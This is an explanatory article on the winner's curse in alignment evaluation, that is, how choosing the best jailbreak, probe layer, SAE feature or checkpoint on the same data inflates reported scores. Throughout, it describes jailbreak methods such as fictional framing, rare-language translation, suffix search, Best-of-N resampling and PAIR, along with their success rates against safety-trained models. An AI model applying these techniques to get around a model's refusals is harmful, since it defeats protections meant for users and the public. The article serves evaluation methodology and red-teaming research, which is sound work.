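# The winner's curse in alignment evaluation: choosing and scoring jailbreaks, probes and checkpoints on the same data

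## What the winner's curse is and where alignment research meets it

The winner's curse is a statistical effect in which the best score among several imperfectly measured options is, on average, higher than that option's true value. The name comes from auctions, but the effect occurs whenever someone chooses an option by its score and then reports that same score. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and to find out whether they do, often involves this kind of selection. A team may try fifty ways of getting around a model's safeguards, or forty versions of a lie detector, and report the best one.

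Suppose twenty people each toss a fair coin fifty times, and the organiser declares whoever gets the most heads a skilled tosser. On average the top person will have between 31 and 32 heads, a rate of about 63%. Ask that person for another fifty tosses and the skill disappears: the best forecast is 25 heads, the same as for anybody else. Nobody cheated or miscounted. Each person's count was an unbiased measure of that person's ability, meaning that over many repetitions it would average out at the right answer. The error came in when the organiser looked at twenty counts and kept the highest, because the highest count nearly always belongs to somebody who was lucky. (The person with the fewest heads can expect to improve, for the same reason.)

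The twenty people are the *candidates*, and the one with the most heads is the *winner*. The first thousand tosses, which decided the winner, are the *selection data*. Tosses used only to score the winner are *confirmation data*. *Inflation* is the winner's score on the selection data minus its true performance on new items from the same source, here 63% minus 50%, or about 13 percentage points. Nobody can observe true performance directly, but a second round of fifty tosses can estimate it. That round might give 22 heads or 29, but it doesn't tend to be too high or too low, whereas the winner's first-round score tends to be too high.

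Held-out data counts as confirmation data only if it is used to score the winner. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys published work in which researchers fit a predictive model and then use it to find the best decision rule. Eleven of the papers (21%) set data aside to check the predictive model, but then reported the chosen rule's value from the original model's estimates, without using the held-out data.

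### The choices in alignment research

Much of this research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers train to refuse *harmful requests*, like those for help with building a weapon. A *jailbreak* is a method of getting the answer anyway, such as a fictional framing, a translation into a rare language or a string of odd characters found by computer search. A *judge* then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a program that checks for listed refusal phrases or another language model. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the jailbreak as a success.

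When someone tests a jailbreak, the candidates may be responses to a single request. The tester collects many, keeps the most harmful one and counts the request as a success if that response passes. The candidates may also be configurations of the attack, with different wordings or search lengths. The tester then tries many configurations across a whole set of requests and reports the highest ASR.

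Whether the reported number is wrong depends on the *target quantity*, the exact thing it is meant to estimate. If real attackers can ask a hundred times, it is sensible to report the share of requests that the model complies with at least once in a hundred attempts. That figure misleads only when someone reads it as the success rate of a single attempt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for prompt tuning, where a program searches for the wording that makes a model score best on a test. It separates the question of which prompt looked best on the items used in the search from the question of what performance to expect on fresh items after running the same search again. The winning prompt's score is an exact answer to the first question, but people usually quote it as an answer to the second.

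Researchers also choose which part of a model to examine. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on those activations, for example to tell deceptive statements from honest ones. Researchers don't know beforehand which layer carries the clearest signal, so they commonly train a probe at every layer and keep the best. They usually score probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the best layer's AUROC is computed on the same examples used to pick the layer, the winner's curse will tend to inflate it.

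A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is an *SAE feature*, and some seem to correspond to recognisable ideas. A researcher looking for a "deception feature" ranks the whole dictionary by how differently each feature responds to deceptive and honest text, takes the top one and reports how well it separates the two. With thousands of candidates, some will separate a small set of examples by chance.

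Finally, training produces a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the model's weights saved at different moments. A developer who wants a safe model may test each checkpoint on the same harmful requests, release the one that complied least often and publish its compliance rate from that test. That low rate is partly luck, so the model looks safer than it is. Choosing the most successful jailbreak has the opposite effect and makes the model look easier to break than it is. This can also make a defence look more effective than it is. If the "before" figure is the attack's ASR on the requests used to choose it, and the "after" figure comes from new requests with the defence switched on, part of the drop would have happened without the defence.

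### From oil leases to machine learning

AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* traces the term to a 1971 article by Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Arco. Their job was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco had won everything it bid on and strained its budget for the next couple of years. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, sets out their argument. Several companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts' estimate, and the estimates are right on average but vary widely. Companies with high estimates tend to bid high, so the winner is likely to be a company whose experts overestimated the tract's value.

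The field evidence is suggestive but somewhat mixed. Thaler cites a study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, which found that 62% were dry and only 22% were profitable. A second team, using different assumptions about prices and discount rates, found that the firms would have made money overall, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. A classroom experiment gives clearer evidence. In 48 auctions of jars worth $8 each, business students underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, yet the winners overpaid, bidding an average of $10.01.

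Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse: the winner either pays more than the prize is worth and loses money or, in the milder version, gets a prize worth less than they estimated. The milder version applies to evaluation research, since researchers don't pay for the probe layer they select.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, took the rival bidders away. Their decision maker simply estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the highest. Take three alternatives that are all worth exactly zero, with unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that much. Real differences between the alternatives shrink the disappointment more slowly than one might hope. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their own simulation,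 when the true values stand one standard deviation apart the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time, and the estimate attached to the pick is still 0.54 too high on average. (The original article had printed 0.22.)

So a choice can be good even when the score that justified it is wrong. Discussing the name in *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman (2026) says the fault lies in the naive estimate of what the decision is worth, not in the decision itself. Picking the layer with the highest AUROC is normally right, but it is a mistake to report that AUROC as the probe's expected performance.

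Neuroscientists met the problem in a form much like probing. A brain scan measures activity in roughly 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond to their experiment and analyse those more closely. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called doing both on the same data "double dipping". They found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008, and could not tell whether another 20 contained one.

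To show what double dipping can do, they took scans of people who were looking at pictures of objects and judging them in one of two ways. They used all the scans to select responsive voxels, then split the scans into a training half and a test half. From the selected voxels, they tried to decode which kind of object a person was seeing and which judgement the person was making. Accuracy was above 90% for both, compared with 50% by chance. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they did the selection properly, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of judgement also fell to chance, but the type of object could still be decoded at about 75%. The original accuracies could not have shown that the judgement result was an artefact while the object result was real but exaggerated, because both were above 90%.

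The split into training and test halves gave no protection, because the test half had already been used to help choose the voxels. Many of the distortions in the 42% of papers may have been small, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong. They did point to an incentive, calling circularity "the error that beautifies results", and such an error could survive peer review without anybody intending it.

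The winner's curse also occurs in machine learning. Most learning algorithms have settings, called hyper-parameters, that the researcher has to choose by trial. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) examined the practice of tuning these settings once on all the available data, perhaps in a preliminary study, and then dividing the data into training and test portions to measure the error rate. They compared this with tuning afresh inside each training portion. Tuning on all the data gave a lower measured error rate on all thirteen of their benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even though the classifier had only two settings to tune. A gap of about a point is modest next to the brain-imaging example, but in many cases it was about as large as the differences between algorithms that such comparisons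 are meant to detect.

### Other reasons why a score may not hold up

A disappointing second result does not by itself show the winner's curse. It could also come from contamination, which means that the test items, or close copies, were in the model's training data and the model partly remembered the answers. A secret test set prevents contamination but not the winner's curse, because a model can still rank higher through luck on the particular items in the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about public rankings of language models.

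Errors by the judge are a separate problem from the winner's curse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successes. A language model that also assessed how specific and convincing each answer was counted 2.7%. When the researchers read the final responses of one model, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. Testing on fresh requests would not have exposed the error, because the phrase-matching judge would have accepted the same kind of answer. Some disagreement between judges arises without error, because they define success differently, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes in its comparison of six widely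 used judges.

Distribution shift, where the new data are of a different kind, can also lower a score. A probe trained on short written lies may do badly on long transcripts of a model at work, even if its designers chose the layer carefully. The definition of inflation therefore specifies new items from the same source. If the source changed too, the drop in score would combine inflation with distribution shift, and we couldn't tell how much each contributed.

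The winner's curse arises only when a candidate is chosen from several, whereas contamination, judge error and distribution shift can distort the score of even a single candidate. It can also occur together with any of these problems. For example, a search over many responses will tend to find the ones that fool the judge.

That last possibility leads to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The law overlaps with the winner's curse, and some writers class selection on noise as one variety of it. The more familiar variety works differently. An attacker who searches long enough against a phrase-matching judge will end up with responses that contain no refusal phrases and no useful content either. Their score is high and will stay high on new requests, but it no longer tracks the harm it was supposed to measure. With the winner's curse, the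 score itself fails to repeat, even under the same judge.

Searching too hard can also lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier step by step on a thousand small artificial data sets, for which they could calculate the true error. The error estimate that guided the tuning fell at every step, but the true error fell only for the first 30 or 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the tuning started to fit random quirks of the sample.

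## How large the inflation is: number of candidates, sample size and correlation

Suppose a team writes 20 attack templates, each a fixed wording with a slot for the harmful request. The team tries all 20 on 50 requests and reports the highest ASR. If every template has a true ASR of 40%, the reported figure will be about 53% on average. The inflation depends on how noisy each score is, how many templates the team tried, how much the templates' true ASRs differ and how correlated their errors are.

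### Equally good candidates

A template with a true ASR of 40% might succeed on 17 of 50 requests, or on 24, because the requests are only a sample. The typical size of this sampling error is the *standard error*, e. For pass/fail scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of requests. With p = 0.4 and n = 50, e is 6.9 percentage points. The errors roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For now, we also assume that they are independent across templates, as if each template had its own 50 requests.

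With two templates, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. For example, scores of 36% and 44% average 40%, and half the gap is 4 points. The average is unbiased, but the gap can't be negative, so the higher score is too high by half the average gap. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, shows that if both scores have normal errors with standard error e, the inflation is e/√π, or about 0.56e. For two of the team's templates, that is 3.9 points.

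For K equally good candidates, the expected inflation is e × m(K). Here m(K) is the average value of the highest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is no simple formula for m(K), but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values for up to 200 draws. For 20 it is 1.87, so the winning template's score will be too high by 1.87 × 6.9 = 12.9 points. (The 20 coin tossers had a standard error of 7.1 points, which is why the best of them came out about 13 points too high.)

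| Templates tried (K) | m(K) | Inflation with 50 requests | Inflation with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 200 | 2.75 | 19.0 points | 6.7 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Trying 100 templates rather than 20 makes it only about a third larger, and most of it comes from the first ten. Adding requests reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests.

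A common shortcut replaces m(K) with √(2 ln K), which is accurate only when K is very large. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four candidates. For the 20 templates, it would predict 17 points of inflation instead of 12.9.

Repeating the search on new data doesn't expose the error. In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) considers a second team that collects new data, runs its own search and reports its own winner. In one example, each team picks the highest of 2,981 independent estimates of a quantity whose true value is zero. An estimate chosen in advance would have a standard deviation of 0.100. The winning estimates average 0.354, with a standard deviation of only 0.033. So the two teams will report nearly the same wrong number, and will agree more closely than if neither had searched, even though they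 will almost never have picked the same candidate. A second team with the 20 templates and 50 new requests would likewise tend to report about 53%, usually for a different template. It would have to retest the first team's winner to find out that that template's true ASR is 40%.

### Candidates that really differ

Real templates are not all equally good. Suppose their true ASRs vary around 40% with a standard deviation, s, of 5 points, and each template is again scored on 50 requests. The scores now vary both because the templates differ and because each score contains error. The variances (squared standard deviations) from these two sources add, so the scores have a variance of 25 + 48 = 73 and a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The best of 20 scores will on average be 1.87 × 8.5 = 16 points above the group's average, at 56%.

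Only part of that 16-point lead is real. A template could score 56% without any luck if its true ASR were 16 points above average, but that is more than three standard deviations, and such templates are very rare. An average template could get there with 16 points of luck, which is 2.3 standard errors and also rare. It is much more likely that the winner is somewhat better than average and somewhat lucky. With normal distributions, the expected split is proportional to the two variances, 25 to 48. The real share of the lead is therefore

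s²/(s² + e²) = 25/73 = 34%.

The winner's true ASR is on average about 45.5%, and the other 10.5 points of its measured ASR are inflation. In general, the inflation is m(K) × e²/√(s² + e²), which reduces to the earlier formula when s is zero.

Hu and Tang derive this result for systems that rewrite their own instructions. In their tests, it was about right on average for the first change a system accepted, though several points off in some settings. They note that when the candidates share no error, the result is the same as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of selected parents' advantage will reappear in their offspring. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls the real share the *reliability* of the scores.

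The winner's fall from 56% towards 45.5% on new requests is regression to the mean. Its score moves towards its group's average, here 40%, and falls further when the scores are noisier. The runner-up's score will tend to fall too.

The inflation is smaller than it was with equally good templates (10.5 points rather than 12.9), even though the reported score is higher. The search also helped the team, because its chosen template really is about 5.5 points better than average. With 400 requests, the error variance drops from 48 to 6, so 81% of the winner's lead is real. The winner then scores about 50.4% and has a true ASR of about 48.4%, so the inflation falls to 2 points and the team also gets a better template.

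### Templates tested on the same requests

Researchers usually test all their candidates on the same requests, so the errors in their scores are not independent. If the 50 requests happen to include many easy ones, all 20 scores will tend to be too high. Miller expects scores on the same questions to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, to the extent that the same questions are easy for them.

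Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar the mistakes of 66 image classifiers were on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. For classifiers of equal accuracy, this means a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes.

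To see what correlation does, divide each template's error into a shared part and a part of its own. If the errors of any two templates have correlation r, the shared part has variance r × e² and the template's own part has variance (1 − r) × e². The shared part moves all 20 scores by the same amount, so it can't affect which template wins. Only the templates' own errors can. Their standard deviation is e√(1 − r), so for equally good templates the inflation becomes

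e × √(1 − r) × m(K).

With r = 0.8, the 12.9 points shrink to about 5.8. Biau derives the same factor, as does *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014). The reason is easy to see with two templates, where the inflation is half the average gap between the scores, and an error that both scores share doesn't change the gap.

A team can estimate r from its own table of results. If the team tests every template on the same randomly drawn requests, the correlation between two templates' score errors equals the correlation between their pass/fail results on those requests.

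Three independent templates would have produced about the same inflation as these 20, since m(3) is 0.85 and 0.85 × 6.9 is 5.9 points. The *effective number of candidates* is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same inflation as the correlated ones tried. Here it is about 3. If the team tried 100 templates with the same correlation, the effective number would still be below 5. Candidates in real pools can be even more correlated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) found that 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones.

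The Kish effective size, K/(1 + (K − 1)r), is the number of independent scores whose average would be as precise as the average of K scores with correlation r. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) uses it to check automated searches for strategies after they have ended. For 20 templates with r = 0.8 it is 1.2, which is far too low as a guide to inflation. Even two independent templates produce only 3.9 points of inflation, compared with 5.8 for the 20 correlated ones.

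The correlations are rarely the same for every pair. The 20 templates might be four ideas, each in five slightly different wordings. If the five wordings of an idea succeed and fail on the same requests, the extra wordings add almost no chance of a lucky score. The team has then in effect tried four templates, and the inflation is about 7.1 points. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, as the members of each cluster become identical, the expected maximum comes to depend on the number of clusters, not the number of candidates.

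Combinations of settings also overlap. An attack with ten on/off options has 1,024 possible configurations, but two that differ in a single option often score similarly. Biau models such a search by assuming that each option contributes an independent error, which changes sign when the option is switched. With ten options, the expected maximum is 2.52 standard errors, about the same as for 104 independent candidates.

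An experiment by Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, shows how much the design of a test can matter. They took one language model in eight configurations, which differed in how randomly it chose its words, whether it saw worked examples and whether it reasoned step by step. They first recorded its answers to 4,000 exam-style questions, so that they knew each configuration's true accuracy on that set. Then they repeatedly drew small samples and picked the winner. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was on average 3.09 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration had 8 questions of its own, again 64 in total, the gap was 18.87 points. (Measured against the winner's own true accuracy, which is what inflation means,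 the gaps were about 3.5 and 21.4 points.)

Part of this sixfold difference comes from sample size, since a score on 8 questions has a standard error 2.8 times as large as a score on 64. Most of the rest comes from correlation and from the smaller effect of real differences between configurations when scores are noisier. If a team can run only a fixed number of tests, using the same requests for every configuration is clearly better.

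But sharing requests doesn't remove the shared error. With r = 0.8, the shared error has a standard deviation of 6.2 points in the template example, so all 20 scores could easily be six points too high or too low, and comparing the templates wouldn't reveal it. The average of all 20 scores isn't inflated, because nobody selected it, but its standard error is still 6.2 points, compared with 1.5 if the errors were independent. Similarly, according to Arbuzov, a panel of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

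### When the inflation is small

Real differences between templates and correlated errors often occur together, and the inflation is then much smaller. If the 20 templates differ by s = 5 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected inflation is about 3 points on 50 requests and about 0.4 points on 400, which few people would worry about. The original figure of 12.9 points came from assuming that the templates were equally good and their errors independent, and both assumptions raise the estimate.

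The effect also nearly disappears when one candidate is far ahead. If one template has a true ASR of 75% and the other 19 have a true ASR of 40%, the first will score highest almost every time, whatever its sampling error, so its score is almost unbiased. In Smith and Winkler's example with three alternatives, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 standard errors when the true values are two standard errors apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. Three standard errors is about 21 percentage points with 50 requests and about 7 with 400.

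Scores close to 100% have little room to be inflated. For 20 templates with a true ASR of 97%, the normal formula predicts a winning score of 101.5% on 50 requests, which is impossible. Viakhirev and colleagues had three sets of eight simple classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate. With only eight test items per classifier, the formula predicted that the winner would score 7.6 to 7.9 points above the best classifier's true accuracy. The actual gap was 2.1 to 2.4 points, because scores can't go above 100%. Over all the settings they could measure precisely, the actual gap was typically 0.89 times the predicted gap. This ratio rose from 0.60 with a total of 16 test items to 0.96 with 1,024, so the formula is fairly good for large tests but tends to exaggerate the gap for small ones.

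When true scores are near zero, choosing the highest measured score can add only a few percentage points but still multiply the reported rate. If 20 templates each have a true ASR of 2% and their errors are independent, the best will succeed on an average of 3.2 out of 50 requests, so the team will report an ASR of about 6%. That is only about 4 points too high, but it is three times the true rate, which matters when the model under attack is supposed to refuse nearly everything.

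### Choosing the lowest score

People who build defences look for the lowest ASR, so selection biases their estimates downward. At least when the errors are normal, the lowest of K scores is on average as far below the truth as the highest is above it. If a developer tests 20 versions of a safety instruction on 50 requests, and each version has a true ASR of 40%, the best-looking version will appear to have an ASR of only about 27%.

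The most misleading results are likely to come from defences that already work fairly well. Suppose each of the 20 versions lets through 5% of attacks. Each version then has about an 8% chance of stopping all 50 attacks. If the errors are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one version stops them all, and the developer can report that no attack succeeded. Testing every version on the same requests lowers that chance, but a version that stops every attack may still be no better than the other 19.

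## Jailbreak attempts: keeping the best of many responses to one request

The team with 20 templates chose one template for all its requests. Many jailbreak tests instead select among the responses to each request. The tester sends a request many times, often with small changes, and counts it as a success if the judge accepts any of the responses. The ASR is the share of requests with at least one accepted response.

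If every attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 400, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. This chance rises with the number of attempts even though the model is no easier to break on any single attempt.

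Some requests are harder than others, so the formula applies to each request separately, before averaging. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which a small language model had an average success rate of 27% per try across 128 problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. Its actual success rates imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems.

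Best-of-K is the right measure for an attacker who really has K attempts. If the judge makes no mistakes, the share of requests with at least one success in K attempts is an unbiased estimate of what that attacker would achieve, because the selection is part of what the tester wants to measure. The score is misleading when someone compares it with a one-attempt rate or takes it as evidence that the successful prompts are reliable. If a request works 1% of the time and the tester sends the same wording 90 times, the successful prompt is identical to the original request and still works 1% of the time.

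### Comparing many attempts with one

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examined Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of two attacks on a version of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and had an ASR of 89%. The rival method, GCG, automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and had an ASR of 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

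But they had tried 49 settings and drawn eight responses from each, so their method had 392 chances at every request. GCG had one chance, a single response to the string from the last of its 500 search steps. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The published figures therefore don't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have taken 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search and counted a request as a success if any of them worked.

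They also reran the experiment to test whether the settings themselves made the model less safe, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. The one-attempt ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness), but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. As an extreme example of how this can happen, the one-attempt ASR is 20% whether a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, or every request succeeds a fifth of the time. With 49 attempts, the ASR is still 20% in the first case but practically 100% in the second. Raising the temperature moved the model part of the way from the first case towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from having no real chance to having a small one.

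A third test re-examined Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Each jailbreak had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, a plain request with no jailbreak, had only one. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the baseline ASR was 31%, the best jailbreak's was 88%, and most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got an ASR of 83%.

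The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the 5-point gap between them means little. Many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. Still, a jailbreak given 50 attempts needs to do better than 50 attempts at the plain request, and it isn't clear that many of these jailbreaks did.

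Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario. The rewriting attack led 64% to 32% when it had up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception had one. When both had at most five, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 requests and did not repeat the runs, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

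### How selection multiplies a judge's mistakes

The formula for K attempts assumes that the judge is always right. With a real judge, each extra attempt is another chance for a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that it marks at least one of 50 harmless responses as harmful is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then have an ASR of 64%, even though the judge is 98% accurate on individual harmless responses. With an error rate of 1%, the ASR would still be 39.5%.

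The next table applies the same judge to a model that does give a harmful response on 1% of attempts. The judge accepts every harmful response and 2% of the harmless ones, and the tester stops at the first response the judge accepts.

| Attempts per request | Reported ASR | Requests that would get a harmful response if nobody stopped early | Requests where the first accepted response is harmful |
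|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 78% | 39% | 26% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 87% | 33% |

The last column follows from a formula that Iyengar derives for systems that generate many answers and submit one. The chance of ending up with a right answer (here, a harmful response) is the chance that the judge accepts anything, multiplied by the judge's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision here is about a third, because false alarms are twice as common as harmful responses. More attempts raise the chance that the judge accepts something but don't raise its precision, so the last column can never go above 34%.

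In practice the mistakes aren't independent, which makes the inflation smaller. A judge may often be wrong on some topics and reliable on the rest. If its 2% error rate comes entirely from a tenth of the requests, where it wrongly accepts 20% of harmless responses, then 50 attempts will produce false successes on nearly all of those requests. The false ASR is then 10%, rather than the 64% expected from independent mistakes. Testers who know only a judge's average error rate can't tell whether its mistakes are independent or concentrated on certain requests.

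A response that passes the judge only after many attempts is more likely to be a false positive than one that passes early. With the same judge, a request that really produces a harmful response on 10% of attempts will usually pass within the first ten, and 85% of its accepted responses are harmful. A request that really succeeds once in a thousand attempts takes about 48 attempts to pass on average, and only 5% of its accepted responses are harmful. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where accepted answers were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts to pass an imperfect check.

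The best evidence for jailbreaks comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). They ran five attacks on four models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had accepted as harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of all the attacks, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack's responses.

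This correction can go too far. In the table, multiplying the reported 78% by a precision of one third gives 26%, but the model would have given a harmful response to 39% of the requests within 50 attempts. The tester stopped at a false alarm and never saw the real successes that came later. Schwinn and colleagues advise testers to collect several accepted responses per request, which makes it more likely that at least one is really harmful. (Their title refers to the finding that other judges did little better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. Since every response in the test had already passed one judge, the result probably makes judges look worse than they are on ordinary responses.)

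Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 model. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under the phrase-matching judge, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under the language-model judge. One of the researchers read the responses and, without a formal definition of success, put the figure at roughly 42%. Some of the accepted responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Sampling repeatedly therefore made the model much less safe, but the most lenient judge more than doubled the apparent effect.

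The choice of judge also changed which attack looked best. Translation into rare languages ranked first of eight attacks under phrase matching and last under the language model. But the language model was more lenient than the classifier on DeepInception, accepting 37.3% of the cases while the classifier accepted none.

One safeguard is to have one model pick the most promising response and another decide whether it counts, as Huang and colleagues did in the Generation Exploitation study. Chouldechova and colleagues compared this with letting the judge do both jobs, in which case any response it wrongly flags can count as a success. Using the separate scorer lowered the ASR only modestly, which suggests that the inflation from a shared judge can be small, at least for these models and requests. However, the test could only detect mistakes that the two models didn't share, and Huang and colleagues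 had trained them in the same way on different examples from the same source. If the same kind of response fooled both models, the ASR would have stayed high.

Shared mistakes are common elsewhere. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. When most wrong answers are accepted by most judges, a majority vote can accept more of them and so make the accepted answers less reliable. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of difficult science questions. Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging the scores of several safety judges did not bring them clearly into line with human ratings.

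### Whether the winning prompt works again

A successful search finds a prompt that worked once. Its success rate on the selection data is one out of one, but its true success rate may be far lower. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured the difference for the attack they introduced in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took the prompts that had produced a harmful response and sent each one again 100 times at a temperature of 1. On average, the prompts worked 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the average ranged from 15% to 46% depending on the model attacked. At a temperature of 0, where a model's responses vary much less, individual prompts tended to either work or fail nearly every time.

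If we treat the fresh responses as the new items in the definition of inflation, the inflation for text prompts is about 70 percentage points. The attack's ASR can still be accurate as a best-of-N figure, but it overstates how often someone who copied one of the prompts would succeed on the first try.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that this kind of luck inflates published ASRs. Attack searches usually accept a prompt as soon as the judge returns one harmful verdict. The researchers ran four attacks against five open models, then asked the judge for ten verdicts on each accepted prompt and counted it as a success only if all ten were harmful. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested. The ASR of one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not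 change.

They conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points, but this doesn't follow. Requiring ten harmful verdicts lowers the ASR even if nobody has selected anything. If each verdict on a prompt is harmful with probability p, the chance of ten in a row is p^10. If nobody chose the prompts for their scores and each has a 98% chance of a harmful verdict, the ASR is 98% with one verdict and 82% with ten, a drop of 16 points, although the 98% was correct. The choice of ten is also arbitrary, and requiring 20 would lower the ASR to 67%.

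The drop seems to measure the judge's inconsistency, and is little evidence of whether the prompts would work again. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, the ASR was the same with ten verdicts as with one. If the target model had written ten new responses to each prompt, some of the verdicts would presumably have differed even with a perfectly consistent judge. The precision of the figures is also unclear, because the discussion of random seeds mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, where one changed result moves the ASR by 10 points, but an appendix gives the size as 1,000.

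A different comparison by Monteuuis and colleagues is better evidence that the search keeps lucky prompts. They changed the search to accept a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, then scored the prompts from both searches by that ten-verdict rule. Prompts from the stricter search scored 12 to 30 points higher. Since the scoring rule was the same, the ordinary search must have accepted weaker prompts. But this comparison still doesn't measure how far an ordinary ASR is from the true rate.

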